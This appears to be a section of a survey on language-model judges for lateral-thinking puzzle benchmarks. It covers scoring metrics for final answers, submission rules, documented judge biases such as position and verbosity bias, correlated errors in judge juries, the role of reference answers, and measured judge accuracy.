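A judge that answers every question well can still spoil an episode by misjudging the player's final answer. The judge has to give a single verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", on free text that contains several claims, whereas a question usually contains only one.

The three-brothers episode from Yue and colleagues shows the difficulty of checking a final answer. On turn 17, the judge rejected the player's first submission, which had the right motive but got one fact wrong about what the narrator then did with his eldest brother's body. The player learned that fact by asking two more questions, and the judge accepted the second submission.

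The accepted answer was also incomplete, because the player never mentioned that the two brothers were twins, which is the first fact in the solution. The judge therefore treated one fact as essential and another as optional. Most people would probably do the same, but a more lenient judge could have accepted the first submission, and a stricter one could have rejected the second, making the episode a failure.

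People also disagree about such cases. Chen and colleagues had three people judge the final answers to each of 60 puzzles. The three always agreed on the easy and hard puzzles but only 87.5% of the time on the medium ones. The method of checking matters most for answers that are partly right.

### Exact match

If the answer is a name or a number, a program can do the check. With ŷ as the submission and y* as the hidden solution, the score is

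$$s=\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}=y^{*}\}$$

The Entity-Deduction Arena uses a looser check that searches for the entity's name. Text matching always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it works only if the solution has only one correct wording. It would reject "couch" when the solution is "sofa", and a search for "dog" would accept "hot dog". The designer can list the synonyms and require the player to submit the name alone. For mathematical answers, the program has to test whether two formulas are equal, not whether their text is the same, because the player can write $\binom{k}{n}2^n$ with factorials.

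The four-digit numbers in AR-Bench have no such problem. Zhou and colleagues require an exact match for the final score, but also track how close each guess is. Each digit in the right place earns one point, each correct digit in the wrong place earns half a point, and the total is divided by four. If the secret is 4271, the wrong guess 4127 earns (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

### Counting the facts

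An explanation has no standard spelling, so in LatEval Huang and colleagues count how many of a puzzle's annotated key clues the player's answer mentions:

$$AC=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}I(c_i,a)$$

Here c is the list of clues, about 3.7 per English puzzle, and a is the player's answer. I(c_i, a) is 1 if the host model marks the answer as mentioning clue c_i, and 0 otherwise.

For example, TurtleSoup-Bench has five key clues for the puzzle about the drama critic: the threat has a purpose other than killing, the woman's appearance is a disguise, the critic's past work caused the incident, the scene is a staged performance, and the aim is to prove a professional skill. Suppose a player answers that an actor, angry about a bad review, has disguised himself as a woman and is staging a threat to frighten the critic. That answer includes four of the five clues and scores 0.8, but it misses the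 aim of proving a professional skill, which is the clue that explains the scene. The score is also high because two of the clues are nearly the same fact, that the threat isn't real.

This formula does not penalise false statements. A player that offers three rival explanations gets credit for the clues in all of them, and long answers have an advantage. Huang and colleagues noticed that Claude tended to summarise its earlier questions in its final answer, which made it easier to cover the clues. On the Chinese puzzles with GPT-4 as host, Claude's questions touched on fewer clues than GPT-3.5's did (54.2% against 67.6%), but its answers covered more of them (16.1% against 9.5%).

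The scores still put answers in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with human scores was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the player. This doesn't show that the scores are at the right level, since a metric that scores every answer too high can have a perfect rank correlation.

### Similarity scores with thresholds

The metric in TurtleSoup-Bench gives credit for near matches. DeepSeek-R1 splits the solution into two to five logical points and three to eight details. For each one, it finds the closest statement in the player's summary and rates the similarity s from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues then apply two thresholds:

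$$f(s)=\begin{cases}0 & s<0.5\\ s & 0.5\le s<0.8\\ 1 & s\ge 0.8\end{cases}$$

The lower threshold removes weak matches, and the upper one gives full credit to close paraphrases. A third score compares the player's conclusion with the whole solution, and the total is

$$S=0.3\,S_{\text{logic}}+0.3\,S_{\text{details}}+0.4\,S_{\text{conclusion}}$$

Suppose the model compares the submission about the angry actor with three logical points. It rates the actor's purpose at 0.45, the disguise at 0.70 and the role of the review at 0.85. The thresholds turn these ratings into 0, 0.70 and 1, and their mean gives a logic score of 0.57. The same submission scored 0.8 by counting clues, and a judge with only two verdicts would probably mark it incorrect.

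Small differences near a threshold have large effects. If the model had rated the purpose at 0.50 instead of 0.45, the mean would have risen to 0.73. The weights also matter when scores are close. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, weighting the three scores equally would put the player without the key-clue mark slightly behind the one with none of the special components (46.71 against 46.80) instead of slightly ahead. Both gaps are too small to be meaningful, but a leaderboard would still rank one player above the other.

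The scale is also hard to interpret, because a score of 57 doesn't mean that a player solved 57% of the puzzles. Four experienced human players averaged between 67.9 and 75.1, depending on the type of puzzle. Nobody marked their summaries by hand, so the missing points could come from unsolved puzzles or from correct explanations that the metric scored too low.

### Comparing characters and comparing meaning

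For the situation puzzles in AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues score the final answer with *character-level F1*, which needs no language model. If m is the number of characters that the submission and the solution share, counting repeats, the usual formula is

$$F_1=\frac{2m}{|\hat{y}|+|y^{*}|}$$

where the bars stand for length in characters. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, object that the metric ignores order, so a random shuffle of the solution's characters gets a perfect score, while a faithful paraphrase may get a low one.

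The objection also applies to ordinary sentences. Suppose the solution to the Ah Xing puzzle were "the child took him for a pupil". Ignoring spaces, three possible submissions would score as follows:

| Submission | F1 | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the pupil took him for a child | 1.00 | no |
| the child gave him a coin | 0.64 | no |
| he was mistaken for a schoolboy | 0.60 | yes |

The correct answer comes last. The effect may be weaker for longer texts, but English sentences share most of their letters whatever they mean, so the metric isn't suitable for deciding whether a player has solved a puzzle.

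Echarghaoui and colleagues used the same puzzles but replaced F1 with *semantic equivalence*. A language model decides whether the submission implies the solution, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and then makes the same decision in the other direction. The submission passes if neither direction is a contradiction and at least one is an implication:

$$\mathrm{Eq}=\mathbf{1}\big[\text{contradiction}\notin\{e_{\rightarrow},e_{\leftarrow}\}\ \wedge\ (e_{\rightarrow},e_{\leftarrow})\neq(\text{neutral},\text{neutral})\big]$$

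Here e_→ is the result from submission to solution, and e_← is the result from solution to submission. The check handles paraphrase and word order, and it catches contradictions that counting clues would miss. It is meant to accept answers that leave out minor details.

However, the formula treats minor and major omissions alike. "The child said something that flattered him" follows from the solution to the Ah Xing puzzle and contradicts nothing in it, so it would pass, even though it explains almost nothing. Requiring the answer to imply the solution as well would prevent this, but would also reject a good answer that leaves out the threat of a big brother. The designer needs a test that requires the answer to imply the important facts but lets it omit the rest, so someone must decide which facts are important.

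### Other explanations that fit

A submission can also explain the story well without matching the solution. In one of the hard puzzles from Chen and colleagues, two men are fighting and both suddenly fall to the floor. In the solution, kidnappers have threatened to kill one boxer's daughter if he wins, so when his opponent faints, he throws himself down too. A double knockout would explain the opening story just as well, and a player that doesn't ask the right question may never get a reply that rules it out.

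Chen and colleagues suggest running each puzzle several times and keeping the attempt closest to the solution, though they ran each puzzle only once in their comparison. Keeping the best attempt raises every score. With three runs, a player that solves a puzzle 30% of the time would be credited with solving it 66% of the time. Accepting only the hidden solution and telling the player so in the rules is simpler, since the task includes asking enough questions to rule out the alternatives.

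### What "incorrect" tells the player

If the player may try again, the verdict is also information, but not very precise information. Suppose a submission makes five independent claims, and the player is 80% sure of each. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. After "incorrect", the player's confidence in any one claim should fall to

$$\frac{0.8-0.8^5}{1-0.8^5}\approx 0.70$$

Each claim is still probably true, so the player should keep most of the explanation and test its parts. The player in the three-brothers episode did this by keeping the motive and asking about the body. A player that takes "incorrect" to mean the whole explanation is wrong would discard the part it had right.

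The verdict also covers two situations, a false claim and a missing fact. The player should reconsider its explanation after a false claim and add to it after a missing fact. A third verdict, "incomplete", would separate the two, but the player would also learn from it that everything it had written was true. A player could use this to confirm several claims in one round, so two verdicts are probably better for a test of questioning, provided the player knows in advance how complete its answer has to be.

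### The price of a submission

Benchmarks differ in how many times the player can submit an answer. In LatEval, AR-Bench and TurtleSoup-Bench, the player submits once, after it has finished asking questions. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, it can submit any number of times, but each submission uses one round.

Using up one round lowers a player's chance of solving the puzzle only slightly. Yue and colleagues reran the puzzles with lower round limits, and Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4% with 5 rounds and 30.4% with 20. Each extra round added about 0.9 percentage points on average. By this rough measure, a player gains more from submitting an answer with even a 5% chance of being right than from asking another question. Questions may help even less late in an episode. In AR-Bench, the share of key questions that players had resolved rose by 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5 between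 rounds 20 and 25.

Deducting more rounds for each submission would discourage such guessing. It would also give the judge fewer chances to accept a wrong answer, which a later section covers. But it can penalize sensible play. If a submission had used two rounds, the player in the three-brothers episode would have run out of rounds after turn 19, knowing the right explanation but unable to submit it. A larger deduction also gives players more reason to phrase a complete guess as a question, so it works only if the software counts those guesses as submissions.

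For situation puzzles, each submission can reasonably use up one round, perhaps with a limit of three submissions. The designer can also report how often the first submission was correct, which needs no extra runs. If the answer comes from a short list, the player should get only one submission. AR-Bench's detective cases have five suspects, so a player with five submissions could find the murderer without asking any questions.

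### Writing the acceptance standard

Whatever the price, the designer should write down before any run what counts as a correct answer to each puzzle. For Ah Xing, the standard could be:

| Part of the standard | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Required | The child took him for a pupil. He is an adult. He was pleased because he looked young. |
| Optional | His exact age, the question about his class, the threat of a big brother |
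| Harmless additions | Details that the solution doesn't contradict, such as that he had been worrying about his age |
| Additions that make the answer wrong | Another reason for his delight, such as a bet; a claim that he really was a pupil; two rival explanations |

The judge then marks each item separately, and a program works out the verdict. If r_i is 1 when the submission contains required fact i, and d_j is 1 when it contains disqualifying statement j, the verdict is

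$$V=\prod_i r_i\prod_j(1-d_j)$$

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average of the r_i gives partial credit from the same marks, and the designer can report it after the run without showing it to the player.

The list of required facts should be short. If an answer must contain three facts, and the judge marks each one correctly 97% of the time with independent errors, it will recognise all three in a perfect answer only 91% of the time. The standard also needs a rule for facts that the player established through questions but left out of its submission. The simplest rule is that the submission must be complete on its own, because the judge can then check it without reading the conversation.

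To test the standard, the designer can write about ten submissions per puzzle, including vague answers, answers missing one fact and correct answers with a false addition. Two people then separately apply the standard to them. Where they disagree, the standard needs another sentence. For example, they might disagree about "he was happy that the child thought he was young", which doesn't mention school.

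The designer can change the standard after the scored runs, but doing so is awkward. If the new standard accepts a submission that the judge rejected, the designer can count the puzzle as solved on that turn. If it rejects a submission that the judge accepted, the episode ended too early, with rounds left to play, and the designer has to resume it from that turn or run it again.

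## Biases and errors found in language models used as judges

The final-answer check is the part of the judge's job most like grading, and researchers have studied judges that grade answers far more than judges that answer questions. In a typical experiment, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The researchers then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and count how many verdicts change.

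Researchers named most of the biases in 2023 and 2024. A judge with *position bias* favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, and one with *self-preference* favours its own answers. Judges may also react to an answer's length (*verbosity bias*), to signs of expertise such as citations (*authority bias*) or to emotional tone (*sentiment bias*). The figures from those years describe models that few evaluators would choose today, and some of the biases have since shrunk or changed direction.

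### Position bias

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies and found severe position bias in two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges and found that even the four stronger ones changed 11.7% to 14.7% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from five models released in 2026.

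| | Norman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lukassen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 21 models, the newest from early 2026 | Four Qwen3 and four MiniMax models | Five models of 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Answer pairs | MT-Bench: chat answers with human votes | LLMBar: many wrong answers that look good | 439 pairs from public preference datasets |
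| Measure of position bias | Distance of the first answer's share of wins from one half | Share of verdicts that change with the order | The same share, minus changes on plain repetition |
| Result | 0.002 to 0.192 | 11.7% to 14.7% for MiniMax, 32% for the smallest Qwen3 | At most 6 in 100 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the first answer both times in 10 pairs, the second both times in 4, and the same answer regardless of order in the other 86. By Yang and colleagues' measure, 14% of its verdicts depend on the order. But the first answer wins 106 of the 200 comparisons, so by Norman and colleagues' measure the bias is only 0.03. In general, if f₁ is the share of pairs in which the judge always picks the first answer and f₂ the share in which it always picks the second, and there are no ties, then

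$$\left|P(\text{first wins})-\tfrac12\right|=\frac{|f_1-f_2|}{2}$$

A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts can therefore score at most 0.074 on this scale, below the 0.10 that Norman and colleagues call severe. They also counted changed verdicts for 16 of their judges. The median share of verdicts changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Yang and colleagues' figures fall between these medians.

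Lukassen and colleagues report lower figures partly because they subtract the changes that occur when the judge gets the same prompt twice. Two of their five judges changed about 9% of their verdicts when they got these prompts a second time. If such a judge changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap, subtracting that 9% would leave an excess of only 6 in 100.

The models have also improved. On the same prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had excesses of 37 and 21 in 100, so differences in the definition or the task can't explain the drop to 6. But the improvement may not extend to every kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight had position bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

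Decision models are obvious candidates for an answering judge because they can only choose from a fixed list. They are also cheap, and six of the eight repeated nearly all their verdicts. However, two of them were more easily influenced than Qwen3.8-27B, the language model they were built from. When the prompt included a note that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond what would be expected by chance, while the two decision models changed 26 and 27.

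### Verbosity bias

The results on verbosity differ even more. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless padding text and measured a bias of about 0.13 for the MiniMax models and 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown the classic bias of rewarding it.

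The direction of the bias matters because many tests pad only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding passes such a test easily, since the padding makes it more likely to reject that answer. Lukassen and colleagues found the bias by also padding the better answer. In their material, both answers reach the correct result and the better one is clearer. Padding may reduce that advantage, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable.

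A correlation near zero also doesn't show that length has no effect. A judge might reward useful detail in some pairs and punish padding in others, and the two effects would cancel out. The near-zero correlation is surprising because Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench from the surface form of the answers alone. A judge that agrees with most of those votes would probably show some correlation with length, unless length contributed little to those predictions.

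Padding can easily change a sentence's meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen scientific claims without altering them, using phrases such as "as is well known". For 67.4% of the first 46 such items, at least two of the three annotators thought the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. The team filtered out such phrases, but the annotators still disagreed so often about longer versions that the team dropped those versions from the test.

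### Authority, sentiment and self-preference

In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, citations have also gone from helping an answer to hurting it. The researchers added an invented book, link or quotation to one of the answers. The median decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The 2026 language models were also biased against the better answer when it carried a citation. Distrusting the citations may have been sensible, since all were fake and some were implausible, but only a test with real citations could settle that.

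To test the effect of sentiment, the researchers used answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. An emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also affected, at least as much as the two older ones. Here again, the rewriting may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

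Evidence on self-preference comes from Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*. They compared how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models. On average, the judges accepted more of their own, and the gap was largest when they had no reference answer or one they had written themselves. A correct human reference reduced it. This doesn't have to be favouritism. A model that misunderstands a question will probably find the same misunderstanding convincing when it meets it as a judge. (The next section covers evaluations in which one model is both judge and player.)

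Position bias and self-preference are easy to confuse. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of questions and attributes this to position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so the result could also reflect self-preference, as the paper acknowledges.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias, at 0.192. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, because one that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

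High agreement with people can be misleading too. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human votes on MT-Bench, but its *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, was only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because with three equally common labels the correction would give (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from the agreement figure but apparently not from kappa. An auditor who reports both figures should calculate them from the same replies.

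Chen, Chen and colleagues tested validity more directly by asking seven judges whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. They made harmless edits, such as changing the word order, and edits that made the claim stronger or broader, and three people confirmed which were which. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. Replacing a word like "some" with "all" changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21.0%.

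These figures depend on how readily a judge changes its verdict. The researchers asked for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which harmless edits rarely changed the verdict. A more sensitive cut-off would catch more real changes but also react to more harmless ones. Still, these judges would have scored very well on a test that contains only harmless edits, even though they missed some real changes.

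*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures only repeatability. Two small OpenAI models compared one pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that question. This was a hard test because the answers were close in quality (about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 by the judges' own scores). The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so the 13.6% includes position bias as well as random variation.

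According to the paper, a majority of 11 votes matches the majority of all 50 with a probability of 95% on average. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes weren't enough to reach that level. These probabilities measure agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict, not with the correct answer.

Random variation affects rankings less than individual verdicts. In the full experiment of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline ten times at temperature 0. About 5% of its verdicts changed, but the group of top models stayed the same. Replacing the judge had a larger effect. On one of the benchmarks, Gemini and two Claude Sonnet models disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of the model pairs, which rerunning a single judge wouldn't reveal.

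### Stable and transitive preferences

Researchers can also check a judge's verdicts against each other, without human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called Sage to do this. It contains 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge compares each pair in both orders and may declare a tie.

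Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A stable judge should give the opposite value when the order is reversed. The first measure, *intra-pair instability* (IPI), is the share of pairs for which this fails:

$$\text{IPI}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{y_{ij}\neq -y_{ji}\}$$

The second, *weak total order violation* (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that someone would have to change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed:

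$$\text{TOV}=\min_{O}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{1}\{y_{ij}\neq p_{ij}\}$$

Here O is a possible ranking and p_ij is the verdict it implies. Suppose a judge compares three answers and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer comes first. Its IPI is 0, because every pair is stable. Its TOV is 2, because to fit a ranking, one preference, such as C over A, must be reversed in both orders.

On the easy questions, where six models of very different strength wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. On the hard questions, where one model wrote all six answers, these rates rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. The paper's abstract gives nearly a quarter for both models, which matches only Gemini's rate. The rates for people were 14.5% on the easy questions and 33.2% on the hard ones, but different people judged the two orders, so those rates reflect disagreement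 between people as well as instability.

Circular preferences seem to be a much smaller problem than order effects. Every unstable pair forces at least one changed verdict, so TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini on the hard questions, that minimum is 15 × 0.25 = 3.75, and the measured TOV was 4.08. Circular preferences could therefore account for only about a third of a verdict per question.

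Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. To test this, they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and then use them for every pair. This reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These modest but useful gains support writing an acceptance standard before any run.

### Why a jury gains little from correlated errors

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote, either across several replies from one model or across several models. This works well if the errors are independent, but language models' errors are far from independent, and a judge that gets an item wrong once tends to get it wrong again.

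Yang and colleagues use a *beta-binomial* model to account for this. Each item has its own probability q that a vote on it is right. The average of q over all items is the judge's accuracy p, and its spread depends on the correlation ρ between errors. At ρ = 0, every item has the same q and the votes are independent. As ρ approaches 1, nearly every item is one that all votes get right or all get wrong. Formally,

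$$q\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \alpha=ps,\quad \beta=(1-p)s,\quad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

and the probability that a majority of K votes is right, for odd K, is

$$\sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{k}\frac{\mathrm{B}(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function.

Take a judge with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, which is about the correlation that Yang and colleagues measured for the MiniMax models on LLMBar. Then s = 0.429, α = 0.343 and β = 0.086. With five votes, the model gives these probabilities:

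| Correct votes out of 5 | Independent errors | ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32.8% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 10.8% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 80.7% |

Using five votes instead of one costs five times as much and improves accuracy by less than one percentage point. All five votes agree on 80% of items, including the 10.8% on which all five are wrong, and voting can't correct those errors.

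The model fits the measured results well. On LLMBar, accuracy predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while the corrected predictions were typically off by 0.8. The smallest Qwen3, whose errors were even more strongly correlated, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if the models' errors were independent. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest a reason, since most of the prompts that changed the verdicts of their 2026 language models also changed those of the decision models. Feng and colleagues found that panels of models were slightly more stable. A panel of three weaker models had an IPI of 11.6% on the easy questions, compared with 13.3% for its best member, while a stronger panel improved only from 25.0% to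 24.5% on the hard questions.

Having judges debate is riskier. When Feng and colleagues had one small Qwen model argue with itself in several roles, its IPI on the easy questions rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. A larger Qwen model also got worse on the easy questions but improved on the hard ones. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. However, they don't attribute the gain to the debate, because their software replaced unreadable first-round verdicts with "A" and didn't record how often.

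### What a reference answer changes

A grading judge that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising a correct solution. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, which people had marked as correct or incorrect. They first recorded whether the judge model could answer each question itself. The judge then had to pick the correct answer from a pair, with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The results for GPT-4o, as Cohen's kappa, were:

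| Questions | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o could answer | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o could not answer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Overall, GPT-4o's own answers seem to help it judge, but on the questions it couldn't answer, they halved its already low agreement. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern for judges that use their own answers. With a human reference, GPT-4o did nearly as well on the questions it couldn't answer as on the others.

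A good reference answer can partly make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. When comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4o still scored higher, with 0.64 against 0.56 for Qwen.

The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.61 when the references were its own answers, confirmed by people, and 0.69 when they were human-written, a difference that was not statistically significant. References with a deliberate mistake reduced agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 MT-Bench reference answers written by GPT-4 and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

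The reference also has to suit the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked summaries of articles for errors. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad items, was 0.769 when given the article, 0.552 when given a reference summary instead, and 0.565 when given neither. The reference summary didn't help, because many different summaries of an article can be correct. For questions with one correct answer, the judge did better with the reference (0.919) than with the background text (0.852).

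An answering judge checks the player's final answer by comparing it with the hidden solution, which serves as a reference answer. When the player asks a question, the judge uses the solution more like the article, because it has to find the relevant passage, which may not exist. Good results with reference answers are therefore better evidence that judges can check final answers than that they can answer questions.

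Incomplete references mostly make a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge marked 624 answers against references. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Similarly, an answering judge with a gap in its solution could reject an explanation that the author would have accepted.

A judge may not follow the reference answer even when it is complete. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had judges mark candidate answers against them. Many judges relied on knowledge from their training instead, and common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Ignoring the reference is often useful when it contains a mistake, but it is harmful in a situation puzzle, where the solution may be deliberately strange and the judge must still treat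 it as true.

Better instructions may help with ordinary references. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding only a reference to the prompt brought modest gains, and that including instructions on how to use it worked better.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an older study, but it comes closest to the format of a final-answer check. In it, 13 models compared short quiz answers with references and replied only "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers almost always agreed with each other. Only the three best judge models came reasonably close to them, and even these judges' scores for a tested model could be off by up to 5 percentage points. Many judges were lenient with vague answers, and some occasionally rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word. Current models should make fewer such errors, but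 an audit can easily include exact copies of the solution.

### What carries over to an answering judge

An answering judge reads one question and picks a label, so it has no pair of answers to compare. Some findings about judges that compare answers also apply to it, some suggest it has a similar bias, and others don't apply.

| Finding about grading judges | Relevance to an answering judge |
| --- | --- |
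| Repeatable verdicts can be wrong | Direct |
| Errors are correlated across votes and models | Direct, though the size of the correlation may differ |
| Wrong or incomplete references cause errors | Direct, since the hidden solution is the reference |
| Judges rely on their own knowledge over the reference | Direct, especially for strange solutions |
| Judges miss small changes in meaning | Direct, since one word can change the correct reply |
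| Position bias | By analogy: the order of the labels in the prompt |
| Verbosity bias | By analogy: the length of a question or submission |
| Authority and sentiment bias | By analogy: a player's claims of certainty, or its tone |
| Self-preference | By analogy: questions and submissions from the judge's own model family |
| Preference for one of two answers because it comes first | None |
| Circular preferences among several answers | None, although contradictory replies are a related problem |

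The finding about small changes in meaning needs a separate test, because players often narrow down a solution by changing one word in a question. "Did the man always take the lift?" and "Did the man sometimes take the lift?" may need different replies. The auditor can write pairs of questions that differ only in a word such as "all", "may" or "only" and have different correct replies, then count how often the judge answers both correctly. A paraphrase test can't show that a judge ignores such words, because the judge can ignore them and still pass.

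The evidence that the order of the labels affects the judge's answers is indirect. GPT-4o tended to choose the first of two named options in Braun's experiment, but that could also depend on how often the first option was correct. To measure the effect, the auditor can send the same logged questions with the labels listed as "yes, no, both, irrelevant" and then in reverse, count the answers that change, and subtract the number that change when the same prompt is repeated. A fixed order treats all players equally, but it could still make one reply too common. If the effect is large, the judge can answer each question with both orders, and the software can flag the questions on which the two replies differ.

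In the length test, the auditor needs to pad both questions whose correct reply is "yes" and questions whose correct reply is "no", as Lukassen and colleagues' results show. If the auditor lengthens only the "no" questions, a judge that tends to answer "no" to long questions will look perfect. The auditor should also pad both correct and incorrect explanations in submissions. The padding must not add claims, because an extra claim in a question can change the correct reply.

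Some remedies for bias in grading judges don't transfer to judges that answer questions either. Showing a grading judge two answers in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias between them, but for a judge that answers questions, only the labels can be swapped. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) adds random noise to numerical scores to limit the effect of any measurable bias. Adding noise to a "yes" or "no" would give some players false information.

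## Choosing a judge model and measuring its accuracy

A few teams have directly measured how often an answering judge is wrong, mostly by having people check a sample of its replies. Designers can't infer a particular answering judge's error rate from studies of grading judges.

| Evaluation | Judge | Sample | Correct replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatEval (2023) | GPT-4 | Replies in 50 Chinese puzzles | 90.1% to 98.4%, depending on the player |
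| LatEval (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Replies in 50 Chinese puzzles | 81.0% to 94.5%, depending on the player |
| Entity-Deduction Arena (2023) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 300 replies about things, 300 about celebrities | 96.93% and 97.05% |
| TurtleBench (2024) | GPT-4o | 1,532 guesses, without the easiest ones | 87.66% |
| SPLAT (2024) | WizardLM-2 | Questions from 60 puzzles | 84% to 90%, depending on difficulty |
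| AR-Bench (2025) | Llama-3.1-405B | 200 questions asked by GPT-4o | 96% |
| AFFORDANCE20Q (2026) | Three candidates | 300 questions about physical properties | 85.2%, 93.4% and 95.5% |
| *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) | GPT-5-mini | 1,669 clear yes-or-no replies, checked by two other models | 99.9% |
| *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) | Two models | 200 replies in the medical task | 88%, with another 5% borderline |

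Few evaluators would choose the judge models from 2023 and 2024 today, but their results still show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the questions. In LatEval, Huang and colleagues had three students mark the replies and reported accuracy separately for each of six players. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied by over 13 points between players, even more than GPT-4's, and a single average would have hidden this.

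Zhang and colleagues report error rates of 3.07% for things and 2.95% for celebrities. Neither rate matches a whole number of errors out of 300 (nine errors would be 3.00%), so they may have averaged over several volunteers or left out some replies.

TurtleBench's figure looks much worse, but it describes a harder set of questions. Yu and colleagues annotated 4,448 guesses and removed those that every model judged correctly. This left 1,699 guesses, and a second check of the labels reduced them to 1,532. Every model was therefore right on the 2,749 guesses that they removed. Adding these back gives GPT-4o an accuracy of about

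$$\frac{2749+0.8766\times1532}{2749+1532}\approx 95.6\%$$

By the same calculation, the weakest model, o1-mini, rises from 73.7% to 90.6%. The published 87.66% therefore can't be compared with the 97% from the Entity-Deduction Arena, where the volunteers checked ordinary replies. TurtleBench also counts undetermined guesses as incorrect, so its judges choose between only two labels.

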